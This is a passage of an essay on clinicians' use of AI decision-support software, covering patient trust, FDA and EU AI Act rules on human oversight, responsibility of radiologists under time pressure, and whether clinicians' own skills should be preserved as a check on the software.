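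An advertisement contains little else to judge a doctor by, so a line about AI probably counts for more there than in a consultation. The doctors used for comparison also promised *never* to use AI, and part of the gap may come from people liking that promise. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites other experiments with mixed results. In some, people trusted doctors with AI as much as doctors without it, and in others they trusted the doctors with AI less. Patients also disagree about whether they need to know that their doctor used AI. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he never asks about. Another wanted to be told if AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

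If both sets of results hold up in real life, a physician who mentions AI could drive patients away, and one who overrules it could lose a lawsuit. The easiest course would be to use AI, follow its advice and not tell patients, who would then have no reason to ask whether anyone had checked that advice.

### What the law requires

American law treats a clinician's ability to check advice as a reason to regulate software less. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. Under the statute, which the guidance quotes, excluded software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses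 medical images can't qualify, so the embolism software is a medical device even if the physician can easily check it.

National Law Review reports that when the FDA judges whether a professional can really review the basis for the software's recommendation, it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. This is sensible because an urgent decision leaves little time to study an explanation. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency also will not enforce its requirements for software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. One recommendation is quicker to read than five, but the clinician then has to think of the alternatives unaided.

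The American test does not guarantee that human judgement remains a real alternative. A company can still sell software that fails the test under the rules for medical devices. And because the test concerns the software's intended purpose, a product can pass and still be used on a ward where nobody has time to review its advice.

The rules for generative AI are still undecided. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, responded with *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which describes a scheme that ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

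The European Union's AI Act comes closer to protecting human judgement as a real alternative. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use them to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act covers the ability and authority to overrule the software fairly well. It sets no minimum time for a review, although "support" could include time. It also can't stop a jury from punishing a doctor who overruled the software.

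These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. The Act lists emergency triage systems separately and originally set their start date as 2 August 2026, which the Commission proposed delaying to December 2027 at the latest.

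### Responsibility without a choice

Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 30 seconds for each flagged scan and requires a signature every time. The radiologist may overrule the software but doesn't have time to find grounds for doing so. One could argue that trust turns back into confidence when people can't really use the alternative, as Luhmann said of voters who come to think that voting makes no difference. But the radiologist is still fully responsible, as if relying on the software had been a real choice.

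This argument is only half right about attitudes. A radiologist who no longer thinks of overruling the software does have confidence in it. But a radiologist who knows that the scan deserves five minutes, and can't spare them, is like the physician on the night shift, who depends on the software without confidence or trust.

The part about responsibility is stronger. Clinicians are responsible for failing to consider an option only if they could have used it. Here, managers control how much time the radiologist has, and the manufacturer controls what the radiologist knows about the software's failures. Yet Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They attribute this to people's belief that the human operator is in control, and conclude that responsibility "unduly shifts" to that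 person. The radiologist can still complain that the reviews are a formality or refuse to sign, but this gives them much less responsibility than their signature implies.

A hospital can't tell whether its clinicians have a real alternative just by counting overrides. A month without overrides could mean that the software made no mistakes or that nobody checked its output. Sánchez proposes tracking disagreements and auditing how well clinicians perform without AI. A hospital could run that audit by switching the software off on some days, as the Polish centres did, or by hiding its output on a random sample of scans until the radiologist has answered.

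### When a weaker alternative may be good enough

Human judgement is worth preserving for patients' sake only if patients do better with it. If AI is more accurate than clinicians, as it already seems to be on some written cases, insisting on a strong human alternative may lead to more deaths than it prevents. The Swedish breast-screening trial is the best evidence for this argument. Most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, and the group seems to have been no worse off. Sánchez reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women in that group developed a cancer between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the group with two readers, which rules out a large increase in missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

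Doctors have let skills go before. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they don't need to, because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

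A rough calculation supports Chehade on the question of backup. In the invented example, the AI is right on 88% of scans and the clinician on 80%. Suppose that years of reliance lower the clinician's accuracy to 70%, and that the hospital always follows the AI except when it is out of action, one day in a hundred. Average accuracy is then 0.99 × 88 + 0.01 × 70, or about 87.8%, still far better than the clinician's original 80%. Rare breakdowns are therefore a weak reason for maintaining every clinician's skills.

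But clinical judgement is also a check on the AI, whereas open surgery was never a check on keyhole surgery. Suppose a new scanner lowers the software's accuracy to 65% without anyone noticing. Clinicians who still read scans independently would disagree with it increasingly often, but those who had stopped would have no disagreements to notice. Even skilled clinicians don't reliably detect such problems, though. The Epic model performed badly in hospitals full of them, and it took an outside evaluation to establish how badly. A few people who regularly test the software on cases with known answers would probably protect patients better than thousands of clinicians who each have a vague sense that something is wrong.

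The reply also depends on a fair comparison. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it, but less often than they had before. Whatever the cause, a hospital that compares AI only with clinicians who are used to it but working without it could conclude that the software is indispensable, even though its patients were better off before AI was introduced.

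If the software passes the fairer test, a hospital may have good reason to let it decide some cases alone. The hospital should then test the software regularly and take responsibility for its errors, as it does with the laboratory analyser, instead of making a radiologist who has 30 seconds to check a case responsible for them.
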